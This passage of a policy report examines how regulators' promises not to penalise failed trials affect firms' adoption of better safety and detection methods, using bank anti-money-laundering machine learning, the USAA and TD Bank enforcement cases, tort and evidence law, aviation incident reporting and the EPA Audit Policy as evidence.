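| Blanket relief | $1.75 million | Yes | $1.5 million | No |
| Narrow relief for the trial | $1.75 million | Yes | $4.5 million | Yes |

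Dropping the control might do no harm if the new method is ready to replace it, but nobody knows whether it is ready until the trial is over.

Some firms would have run the trial without any promise. A firm that expects a $5 million benefit goes ahead even when p is 0.2. For that firm, a narrow promise produces no extra testing and does little damage, but blanket relief can still lead it to drop its control.

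B is the benefit to the firm, not to the public. A bank might save $3 million on investigators by using a detector that finds less crime, so some of the expected penalty is useful. Suppose the original 0.2 chance of a penalty consists of 0.15 for old gaps that the trial reveals and 0.05 for harm the firm causes by running the trial carelessly. A regulator can remove only the first part, which lowers p to 0.05, low enough for the trial to go ahead.

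### Why firms would rather not look

According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), firms test too little even when fines give them the right incentive to fix known problems, because looking for a problem makes the regulator more likely to find it too. For example, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal emissions. The state, which would not have known about the emissions without the review, then sought more than $1 million in fines.

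Suppose a firm's factory is causing $10 million of harm that the firm could prevent for $6 million. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm if the firm has investigated, but only 20 percent if it hasn't. If the fine is $20 million, a firm that knows about the problem expects to pay $10 million if it does nothing, so it fixes the problem. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $4 million. Investigating would lead it to spend $6 million on repairs, so it chooses not to investigate.

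Pfaff and Sanchirico would raise the fine for firms that do not investigate. If that fine is $50 million, a firm that has not investigated also expects to pay $10 million, so it does better to investigate and repair as long as the investigation costs less than $4 million. This is almost the reverse of a normal assurance, because it raises the fine for firms that don't test instead of lowering it for firms that do.

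They acknowledge that a regulator can rarely see how hard a firm has looked for violations. They suggest judging this by how the regulator discovered the violation and whether the firm disclosed and repaired it. These signs are all imperfect; for example, a firm can disclose several small violations and keep quiet about a large one.

Dana argued in 1996 that giving firms immunity for what their audits find would weaken their reasons to prevent violations in the first place. This is the same danger as the dropped baseline control, and there is some evidence for it. Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity in US states tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

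But a regulator can offer a large discount without this effect. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that offenders will report themselves if the penalty for reporting is equal to, or slightly below, what they would otherwise expect to pay. The firm that neglected its control faces a 30 percent chance of paying $15 million. If the authority offers a fixed penalty of $4.5 million for reporting, the firm loses nothing on average by accepting. Neglect still costs it $4.5 million, so other firms still have reason to spend $2 million on maintenance. The authority saves the cost of investigating firms that report, and firms that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

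The right discount in this example is 70 percent. It should shrink as the authority gets closer to discovering the problem without help. If the chance of discovery has already risen to 80 percent, the penalty for reporting should be $12 million.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, though they accept that some do not. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that offenders in this model therefore do not have to investigate before they report. A bank that learns of its missed reports only from a trial needs to know the discount for disclosing them before the trial starts. Processing many small reports can also cost an authority more than it saves. Still, Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to make reporting worthwhile, which suggests that regulators have room to offer larger ones.

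### Vague standards

Banks often complain that they don't know what examiners will accept. Such uncertainty can make a firm too careless or too careful, as Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

A firm may take too little care because it might get away with it. But extra care also lowers the chance that a court or regulator will find it at fault at all, so it may take too much. Let L be the expected harm from the firm's activity and q the chance that the authority finds the firm at fault, and let L′ and q′ be how fast each rises as the firm takes more risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

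(1 − q)L′ − q′L

The first term is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for. The second is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm. The firm takes too much risk if the result is positive and is too cautious if it is negative.

For example, a bank could spend $2 million on extra checks that would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $9 million. The checks are wasteful, since they cost twice what they save. But if they also cut the bank's chance of being found at fault from 40 to 10 percent, its expected penalty falls from $4 million to $0.9 million, so it pays for them. A bank that keeps paying for an old system long after a better one has been shown to work may be doing something similar. A clear promise from the regulator about when the bank may stop would free that money for other uses.

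The main objection comes from the same paper. If the authority charges the bank only for the additional harm it caused by falling short of the standard, the second term disappears. In the example, the checks would then reduce the expected penalty by at most $0.4 million, so the bank would not buy them. Under that kind of penalty, uncertainty only makes firms too careless. A regulator therefore can't assume that firms are too cautious just because its standard is vague.

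A regulator can't infer whether an assurance will raise or lower safety from how badly firms want clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that more uncertainty may change a firm's compliance only slightly, in either direction, yet leave the firm much worse off because the risk of a regulator's disapproval is greater. Large companies may therefore accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. According to Baker and Raskolnikov's 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uncertainty hurts firms in this way when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement, which is roughly how bank supervision works. So a bank could sincerely want a comfort letter and still run much the same controls with it as without it.

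### The advantage of doing what everyone does

Courts often judge negligence by comparing a person's conduct with the custom of their trade. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that this penalises innovators and favours those who copy conventional methods. In their example, a doctor invents a way to stabilise the heads of people hurt in car accidents. It costs the same as the customary treatment but permanently injures 2 percent of patients instead of 5 percent.

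Jane's method would injure 20 of 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for the customary method. But Parchomovsky and Stein think doctors who follow custom might defeat every lawsuit, while those who use Jane's method would have to compensate every patient it injures. The safer method would then lead to 20 payments and the customary one to none. The invented bank has a similar problem because its new system misses 20 cases a month that the old rules caught.

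One proposed remedy is for courts to stop giving custom special weight and compare costs and benefits directly. Another is for courts to treat certain innovations as if they were already customary. An assurance for a new safety technique is closer to the second.

Custom may protect firms less than this suggests. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, recalls that Judge Learned Hand said in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. The owner of two tugs was liable for failing to equip them with working radios, although few tug owners did so. A firm that keeps using an outdated method therefore takes some risk too, but that does not help an innovator whose better method fails in a particular case.

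Geistfeld makes a different objection in Jotwell's *Does Tort Law Stifle Innovative Medical Treatments?* (2015). The law can already excuse a doctor who departs from custom because the patient's circumstances are significantly different. This would probably not help Jane, whose method is better for ordinary patients.

Liability can also create demand for safer technology, because doctors buy devices that reduce their risk of being sued. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) found about 14 percent less patenting of medical instruments in US states that capped certain damages. Patent counts don't measure the safety of treatment, but the finding is still a reason to prefer relief for a specific trial over a general cut in liability, because a general cut may reduce firms' demand for better methods.

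Judging every method by the same standard may be part of the problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) argue in *Innovative Negligence Rules* that the required level of care should depend on whether the technology in use reduces or increases expected harm. An examiner could apply this to the bank by setting different expectations for its old rules and its new system, but would first need to know how much harm each prevents.

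### When an improvement becomes evidence

A company that adds a guard to a machine after an accident may worry that the injured person will use the guard as evidence that the machine was unsafe. In US federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (Justia) bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The evidence-law text *Locking the Barn Door* quotes the rule's drafters as wanting to encourage people to take "steps in furtherance of added safety", or at least not discourage them.

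The rule protects a repair but not the investigation that led to it. In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a federal court ruled that an internal report on a death in the line of duty was admissible except for its recommendations. By the same reasoning, a court might exclude the invented bank's decision to switch systems but admit the list of 45 missed cases that led to it. A trial of a new technique mainly produces evidence like that list, so a promise modelled on this rule would have to protect more than the rule does.

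According to the drafters' 1997 note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. Suppose the bank improves its monitoring at half its branches in March, and a fraudster uses one of the other branches in May. The rule would not stop a victim from citing the March improvement.

Judges also disagree about whether the improvement must be connected with the plaintiff's injury. McQuillan (2022), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), an appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a medical cooling device and considered the manufacturer's motive irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a district court required a causal connection between the measure and the injury. McQuillan prefers the *Davol* approach, because otherwise a company could exclude evidence of almost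 anything it did after an accident. A firm that improves its methods for reasons unrelated to a particular injury would get more protection under *Chlopek*.

It is uncertain whether the rule changes what people do. *The Exploding Pinto*, another text on evidence law, points out that there are no data on whether fear of such evidence stops people from making repairs, and that most individuals may not know the rule exists. That lack of knowledge matters less for a large bank, whose lawyers do know the rule. The rule has exceptions that let a plaintiff use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this, or to challenge a witness. Chao, in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, says that plaintiffs' lawyers use these exceptions hoping jurors will treat the repair as proof of fault anyway. Examiners who promise to ignore a pilot's results when they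 judge the old system have to resist the same temptation to treat the results as proof of fault.

### What to promise and what to leave out

A narrow promise has to cover the two risks that stop useful trials. The new method may fail even though the firm ran the trial properly, and the results may be used as evidence against the old method. The promise also has to give the firm a reasonable time to act on what it finds. It has to bind, or at least include, enough authorities that the firm's estimate of p falls below the point at which it would go ahead.

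The assurance should not cover neglect of the baseline control, gaps the firm already knew about, carelessness in the trial or failure to act on the results. People harmed by the trial should still be able to claim compensation. With these exclusions, the expected penalty for neglect stays at $4.5 million and the firm keeps maintaining the baseline control.

However, a narrow promise does little to attract the firms with the worst controls, where a trial might find the most. If a trial were certain to reveal the neglected control to the authority, the firm's expected penalty would rise from $4.5 million to $15 million, so the firm would stay away. The authority could add Kaplow and Shavell's discount, so that a firm that reports and repairs the neglect pays a fixed $4.5 million. The trial would then not raise the firm's expected penalty for neglect, and the firm would still have been better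 off maintaining the control.

Someone also has to decide which gaps count as neglect. In the invented bank, the 30 cases from a new type of customer probably do and the 15 faint patterns probably don't, but many real cases will fall in between. If firms expect examiners to classify most gaps as neglect, p stays high and few will run a trial.

### Other ways an assurance can weaken practice

If protection lasts only as long as the pilot, a firm may prefer to keep a small experiment running permanently, because its expected penalty could rise from $0.75 million back to $3 million once it adopts the new method fully. An end date solves this, but on its own it can also force firms to switch off something that works, as the lapse of the EU's permission to scan messages for abuse images showed. The regulator and the firm could instead agree at the start what counts as success, and extend the protection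 through the changeover if the method succeeds. If the method fails, the firm still has its baseline control.

Firms can also choose trials that will make them look good. A bank could test its new detector only on accounts that it already monitors well, find few gaps and announce that its controls are sound. The regulator can require a random sample of cases, fix the measures beforehand and ask for the results of abandoned trials as well as successful ones. In the model, the protected trial leaves the firm $1.25 million better off, so if these conditions cost more than that, the firm would again decide against the trial. A random sample is usually affordable, but an outside audit of every alert might not be.

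Outsiders may mistake the assurance for approval, as the CFPB complained after its letters to Upstart. To prevent this, an agency can ban recipients from advertising a letter and state in it that nobody has checked whether the method works. Some firms would then lose interest. If $2 million of a firm's $3 million benefit came from marketing, the remaining $1 million would not justify a trial that costs $1.75 million. Losing such trials probably matters little, because a firm that mainly wanted publicity had little reason to design an informative test.

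Officials who approved a trial may hesitate to stop it, because stopping it looks like admitting a mistake. A regulator can reduce this problem by giving the decision to people who did not approve the trial, but they will know the system less well and may take longer to judge a change to it. It can also set a limit in advance, such as the number of serious cases the new method may miss before the trial stops. The limit can't be zero, because the invented bank's new system, though better, would miss a serious case in its first month.

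Finally, an assurance may take pressure off firms that do nothing. US bank supervisors promised in 2018 not to criticise banks that choose not to innovate, and a bank that runs no trial avoids both the costs and any awkward results. Pfaff and Sanchirico's higher fines for firms that don't investigate would change this. But they could be harsh on a small credit union, and regulators would have to decide which techniques every firm should have tested before anyone knew which ones worked.

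A regulator could instead wait until several trials show that a method works, then set a date from which it will expect large firms to use that method or something equally good. The new standard should apply only to future conduct. Otherwise, the next firm considering a trial will expect the results to be used to fault what it did in the past. Even then, firms would share an interest in not finding out whether a method works, since one successful trial could raise costs for all of them. A firm that can sell the new method, or save money by using it, has the best reason to run the trial anyway.

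## Did banks adopt better detection after the 2018 promise?

Banks have adopted some machine learning since 2018, but nobody appears to have shown that the joint statement caused this. Available surveys suggest that adoption changed little between 2021 and 2025. Enforcement is a little more informative, because two large cases since 2018 show how FinCEN responds when a bank mishandles a new monitoring system and when it neglects an old one.

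### What would count as evidence

A good study would count the banks using or piloting new detection methods before December 2018 and follow the same banks afterwards. A rise alone would prove little, because the agencies noted in the statement that some banks were already experimenting with AI. The study would also need to compare these banks with similar firms that did not receive the promise.

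American securities brokers might serve as a comparison group. They too must report suspicious activity, but the agencies addressed the 2018 statement to banks, and the SEC, which oversees brokers, did not sign it. If the share of banks using machine learning rose from 10 to 30 percent in five years while the share of brokers rose from 10 to 25 percent, the promise could explain about 5 percentage points of the banks' 20-point increase, provided nothing else changed for banks alone. Foreign banks would be a worse comparison because supervisors in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong also encouraged the technology.

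Adopting new systems also doesn't necessarily catch more criminals. A bank can use machine learning to close false alerts faster without finding more laundering, so the study would have to ask investigators whether the new systems' reports helped them. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72 percent of their personnel reported using Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations from 2015 through 2018. That figure is at best a baseline, and it does not separate reports by how the bank found the activity.

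The number of reports banks file is also weak evidence of better detection. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly twice as many as in 2018. But fraud rose sharply during the pandemic, and a bank can file more reports by passing on weaker suspicions.

### Adoption in 2021 and 2025

The most useful figures come from two surveys by SAS, a company that sells monitoring software. *Acceleration through adversity* (2021) reports a survey of 852 compliance professionals around the world, which SAS ran with the consultancy KPMG and ACAMS, a professional association. *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI but adoption remains slow* (2025) reports a follow-up survey of 850 ACAMS members.

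| Use of AI or machine learning against money laundering | 2021 | 2021, leaving out "don't know" | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In production | 21% | 25% | 18% |
| Piloting | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Planning to adopt within 12 to 18 months | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| No current plans | 27% | 32% | 40% |
| Don't know | 16% | – | Not reported |

The 2025 answers add up to about 100 percent without any "don't know" responses, so the middle column is probably the fairer comparison. On that basis, the share with a system in production fell by seven percentage points. Reading this as banks switching their systems off would be wrong.

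Different people answered each time, and two employees of the same bank count as two respondents. The headline figures do not separate American banks from the rest.

The gap between planned and actual adoption is harder to dismiss. In 2021, 57 percent of respondents worked at institutions that had a system in production, were piloting one or planned to adopt one within 18 months. If those institutions had all followed through, more than half of a similar group should have had one running by 2025, but only 18 percent did. SAS described adoption as "robust and growing" in 2021 and as modest in 2025.

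Neither survey can show a change since 2018, because the first came more than two years after the statement.

Adoption figures also depend on what counts as adoption. The research firm Chartis surveyed 125 organisations and found that all of them used AI in some form against financial crime, but only 22 percent used it operationally or at scale. The most recent official account is the U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets*, published in March 2026. It describes financial institutions using AI to monitor transactions and reduce false alerts, and experimenting with generative AI to draft suspicious activity reports, but it gives no adoption rate.

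Only a minority of adopters are mainly looking for crime that their old systems missed. In 2025, 38 percent of SAS's respondents named reducing false positives as their priority for AI, up eight points since 2021, while 23 percent named detecting new risks. Detection can improve as false positives fall. In one SAS case study, a regional American bank cut its low-value alerts by 55 percent and filed 29 percent more suspicious activity reports. But SAS chose that customer to help sell its software, and more reports do not necessarily mean more useful ones.

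### Did banks stop fearing their examiners?

FinCEN launched an innovation programme alongside the 2018 statement. From 2019 it held monthly "Innovation Hours", where firms demonstrated their products and discussed obstacles. By February 2021 it had met 65 American and foreign firms, 13 of them at a two-day event with the OCC in New York.

FinCEN's *Innovation Hours Program* (2021) reports that banks reluctant to adopt new technology were often less worried about the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements than about how their examiners, or their own internal and external auditors, would react if they tried something new. FinCEN expected the statement, and its inclusion in examiners' procedures, to ease this concern "over time".

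This is the best official evidence that the fear was real and that the statement had not removed it after two years. But it is mostly second-hand, because FinCEN heard it largely from technology companies. Their customers may blame examiners out of politeness rather than say that a product is too expensive. The evidence also mentions auditors, whom the 2018 promise did not cover. An external auditor who dislikes a new model can still write a critical report, which an examiner may then read.

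FinCEN also heard about obstacles unrelated to punishment. Banks did not always know which products existed, and they hesitated to share customer data with competitors. Developers lacked realistic financial crime data to train and test their systems, so FinCEN planned to create an artificial dataset. FinCEN counted its meetings and described their themes, but did not track how many banks later bought or piloted a product.

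About two years after the statement, *Banks face explainability challenges for AML models*, an article on Risk.net, reported that some banks feared the supervisors would reverse their stance, even though the banks' early pilots had gone well. By 2025 more compliance staff seemed to share that doubt. The share of SAS's respondents who said their regulator encouraged AI fell from 66 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025, while the share who called their regulator resistant to change rose from 6 to 13 percent.

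People with no plans to adopt do not clearly cite fear of examiners as a reason. In 2021, 39 percent of them cited the budget, 35 percent said adoption was "not a regulatory imperative", 20 percent cited a lack of skills and 6 percent gave another reason. In 2025, the lack of a regulatory imperative came first at 37 percent, ahead of the budget at 34 percent, and other reasons had risen to 19 percent.

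Fear of punishment was not one of the listed answers, so it could be part of that 19 percent. It could also explain some of the budget answers, since a bank that expects trouble with examiners will budget for more lawyers and documentation. Still, more than a third of these respondents were waiting for a regulator to require the technology, and a promise not to punish trials gives them no reason to start one.

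GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention" related to AI since the 2020 fiscal year. These are formal notices that a bank must correct a deficient practice. The OCC's reviews of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 led to recommendations but no such notices.

About three notices a year is few for an agency that supervises roughly a thousand banks, and is little evidence of a campaign against AI. But the 17 notices cover every use of AI, including lending, and the GAO does not say how many concerned a trial. Some industry representatives and financial institutions told the GAO that firms were cautious because they were unsure how regulations might apply. The GAO warns that its interviews cannot be generalised to all companies.

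### USAA: a test that went badly

Examiners' findings are normally confidential, so public penalties are the clearest evidence of how the agencies treat a trial. In March 2022 FinCEN imposed a $140 million penalty on USAA Federal Savings Bank, which serves members of the US military and their families. FinCEN reduced the amount owed by $60 million to account for a penalty the bank paid to the OCC. Both agencies had signed the 2018 statement.

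FinCEN's consent order covers failings from January 2016 to April 2021. The bank's compliance staff did not keep pace with its growth, and it missed its own deadlines for fixing its programme. It also failed to report at least 3,873 suspicious transactions properly and on time.

Meanwhile, the bank was replacing its monitoring system. In an initial test, the new system missed about 1,300 cases that the old one had flagged, including at least 160 that had led to suspicious activity reports. The bank adopted the new system without first closing these gaps. The new system also produced more alerts than staff could handle, and the backlog reached about 90,000 alerts and 6,900 cases.

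FinCEN penalised the bank for how it responded to the results, not for running the test. A bank that found the same 1,300 misses but kept the relevant old rules running while it fixed the new system would have been in a much better position. This distinction is consistent with the 2018 statement, in which the agencies protected unsuccessful pilots but required banks to keep meeting their obligations. The test was also a small part of a case about five years of wider failings, so the bank would probably have faced a penalty even without the test.

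The order may still discourage other banks. FinCEN did not say how many misses a bank may accept if the new system finds more elsewhere. As with U.S. Bank, the results of an internal test appeared in a public enforcement document. A lawyer could reasonably advise a bank to decide how it will handle bad results before it runs the test.

### TD Bank: a system left alone

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, made the opposite mistake. It failed "to substantively update its transaction monitoring program from at least 2014 to 2022", according to the plea agreement quoted in Bradley's *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024). In October 2024 the bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to resolve cases brought by the Justice Department, FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the ABA Banking Journal reports.

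The main reason seems to have been money. Senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, were not supposed to grow from year to year. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* reports that the bank intentionally left domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts and most cheques out of its automated monitoring. As a result, 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, went unmonitored between 2018 and 2024.

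Old technology made it harder to improve detection. Compliance Podcast Network's *TD Bank* describes a consultant's 2021 finding that the bank's systems limited its ability to add or adjust monitoring rules. Such limits make it hard for even a willing bank to run a pilot.

FinCEN's share of the penalty was $1.3 billion. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank admitted only the facts it had already admitted in its plea agreements. It agreed to a look-back by an independent consultant, and FinCEN appointed a monitor to oversee a review of the whole programme. Regulators also capped the assets of its US banks, which may have hurt the business more than the fines.

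The 2018 promise not to penalise banks that choose not to innovate did not help TD, because it covered only banks whose existing programmes suited their risks. TD also could have fixed its largest gap without machine learning, since applying ordinary rules to cheques and electronic transfers would have been a big improvement. The bank left its monitoring largely unchanged for about four years after the promise, which suggests that an assurance does little for a firm held back by its budget.

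Neither case shows the agencies breaking their promise, but published penalties are poor evidence of whether they have kept it. Penalties involve the worst failures, whereas the statement mainly concerned everyday supervisory criticism. If an examiner unfairly criticised a carefully run pilot, there would usually be no public record of it.

### Costs, vendors, fines and validation rules

Several other influences were at work in the same years, so no particular share of today's adoption, or of any increase in crime detected, can be attributed to the 2018 statement. The low adoption figures do not show that the statement failed either, since adoption might have been lower without it.

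Cost is probably the strongest influence on adoption. The U.S. Treasury says that AI may lower compliance costs over time but requires large upfront spending, which smaller institutions may be unable to afford. Firms also told Treasury that they still run old rules-based systems alongside machine learning ones. In 2021, 33 percent of SAS's respondents expected to adopt earlier because of the pandemic, and 28 percent expected to adopt later.

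Banks rely on vendors for advice. In the 2021 survey, 54 percent of respondents considered technology vendors or advisory firms the best source of good practice on AI, against 22 percent for trade organisations. Vendors may also have spread the supervisors' message. In the month the agencies issued the statement, the software company Verafin told banks in *FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Encourage Banks to Innovate* (2018) that they could "participate with confidence". If that helped to persuade a bank, both the statement and the sales effort deserve some credit, and no survey could separate their effects.

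Banks have reason to fear fines both for keeping an outdated monitoring system, as the TD case suggests, and for replacing one hastily, as the USAA case suggests. A bank that studied both cases would probably improve its monitoring slowly and keep the old rules running, which is roughly what Treasury's respondents describe.

The rules on validating models are the obstacle regulators could most easily change. Under the 2011 guidance, people independent of a model's developers were supposed to check its design, data and results before the bank relied on it, and to keep checking afterwards. Such checks are difficult for models that detect money laundering, because a bank rarely learns which customers were really launderers, and harder still if nobody can explain why the model flagged a customer. In 2021 the agencies issued a separate statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering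 systems and asked for comments.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which is firmer wording than the "should not" the agencies used for pilots in 2018. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

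KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that, despite the relief, examiners can still criticise a bank if poor management of a model is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank whose poorly tested detector misses reportable cases could face such criticism. The new definition of a model also excludes simple deterministic rules but includes most machine learning, so a bank that replaces a cash threshold with a statistical detector takes on checks that the threshold did not need. The guidance does not cover generative AI, and the agencies planned to ask for information about it separately.

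If validation was a major obstacle, adoption should now speed up, especially at large banks. The cause of any increase will be difficult to identify, though, because FinCEN proposed its new programme rule in the same month. Supervisors could settle much of this by having their examiners, who already visit every bank, record whether each one had run a trial, what the trial found and whether any criticism followed. They could publish the totals without identifying any bank, and the OCC's count of 17 AI-related notices shows that an agency can produce such figures.

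## What do aviation, environmental law, medicine and financial sandboxes show?

Nobody measured what the 2018 promise to American banks achieved, but authorities in other fields have made similar promises, some since the 1970s. The best evidence comes from environmental law, where researchers compared factories that reported their own violations with similar factories that did not. Aviation authorities have made such promises for much longer, but there is weaker evidence that the promises themselves made flying safer.

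### Aviation: reports in return for leniency

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched an incident reporting programme in 1975. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the agency offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported incidents promptly, and promised not to use the information against them. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pilots and others in the industry still had misgivings, because the agency collecting their reports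 could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot suspend anyone's licence, to collect the reports instead.

Pilots who file safety reports now get two kinds of protection, which AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity stops the FAA from using a report against the pilot who filed it. Transactional immunity removes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from an air traffic controller. A pilot may file any number of reports but can escape a penalty only once in a given period.

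NASA (2021) sets out the conditions for escaping a penalty:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

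Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot keeps the licence and pays no fine, but the finding rules out another waiver for five years. This is a sensible compromise because it stops a careless pilot from relying on the waiver repeatedly.

NASA also makes it hard for anyone to trace a report. Under FAA's *AC 00-46E*, an earlier edition of the circular that governs the programme, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. However, it forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the relevant agencies with the names still on them.

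The programme persuades people to report. According to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. But many pilots file because they think they may have broken a rule and want the waiver. The volume therefore shows that they value the waiver, but it is much weaker evidence that flying is safer.

A smaller programme shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report through their own company, and a committee that includes the FAA decides whether to accept each report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 participating members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that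 winter weather, better training or a drop in participation might explain the decline. A weather effect would be harmless and better training would be welcome, but a drop in participation would mean that the programme was failing.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports for the whole year, so members filed about 1,000 in the second half and the decline seems to have levelled off. The foundation still planned to watch for "reporting fatigue".

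The action programme has its own exclusions, known as the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that if the committee rejects a report for one of these reasons, the FAA may use the report's contents as evidence. If the committee rejects it for another reason, the FAA will not use the contents but may start an independent investigation because of what it has learned. A bank with the same protection could therefore still face an investigation by an examiner who had read its list of missed cases.

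### Flight data that nobody reported

Flight-data monitoring is closer to a bank's parallel run, because it finds problems that nobody has reported. Airlines routinely download recorded data from their aircraft and search it for events, such as hard landings or unstable approaches, that pilots may not have noticed or may have preferred not to mention.

Airlines and pilots' unions worried that the recordings would become a continuous supply of evidence against them. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved monitoring programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must have procedures for correcting the problems it finds and telling the FAA about the corrections, and it must give the agency aggregate data. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline doesn't keep to its plan.

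The FAA's promise is stronger than the one bank supervisors made in 2018, because the FAA put it in a regulation and wrote "will not" rather than "will not necessarily". A similar rule for banks would stop FinCEN from using the 45 cases as evidence, but would require the bank to write rules for its new type of customer. Such a rule would be harder to justify for the missed reports themselves, because an airline can correct a bad approach by retraining pilots, while a bank that missed a launderer last year still has to report them to the police.

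The effect of either kind of aviation protection on accidents is uncertain. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes a 2004 GAO report, which found that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" for the reporting system, then almost 30 years old. The Air Charter Safety Foundation notes that accidents have declined over the past 20 years while flight hours have increased. Better aircraft, training and warning systems must explain some of the decline. Researchers also lack an obvious comparison group, since the NASA programme is open to every American pilot.

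Millions of reports have probably prevented at least some accidents. A single warning about the approach to Dulles might have saved 92 people. This is a reason to share the information, but nobody has shown how much of it pilots would have supplied without the waiver.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 for companies that look for their own violations. A company normally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent it from happening again. The EPA then reduces or waives the penalty and gives what Toffel and Short call "a loose assurance" that it will not refer the case for prosecution.

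The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent danger, as well as repeats of recent violations. A company also gets no credit for a violation it found through monitoring that the law already required.

A company that qualifies may still have to pay something. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the EPA reduces only the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It can still recover the economic benefit of breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by installing pollution equipment late and would also face a $300,000 fine for seriousness. If it discloses the violation, it may pay $200,000 instead of $500,000. It does not profit from the delay, so other factories have no reason to wait.

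Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, but most of the violations were minor. Stafford's *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (2007) reports that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed from 1994 to 1999 and found that over 90 percent of the disclosures were of reporting and record-keeping violations. Some of these matter, because a factory that fails to report toxic emissions leaves its neighbours uninformed. Still, the pattern fits the worry that firms disclose small violations and keep quiet about large ones.

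### Did the factories that disclosed become cleaner?

Toffel and Short tested this with data on factories and other facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. They compared how the two groups changed afterwards.

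They measured safety by counting "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions from abnormal events such as a ruptured tank. This was a good measure because regular audits should catch worn equipment and poor training before they cause a release.

| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities that did not disclose | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
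| Number of one-time toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could be chance |
| Number of Clean Air Act inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

Facilities in the sample averaged 1.7 of these releases a year beforehand, and those that disclosed then had about 0.35 fewer than the comparison group. The reduction is meaningful, but it came almost entirely from facilities that were already complying. Facilities with recent violations, where regulators would most like to see improvement, showed no clear reduction.

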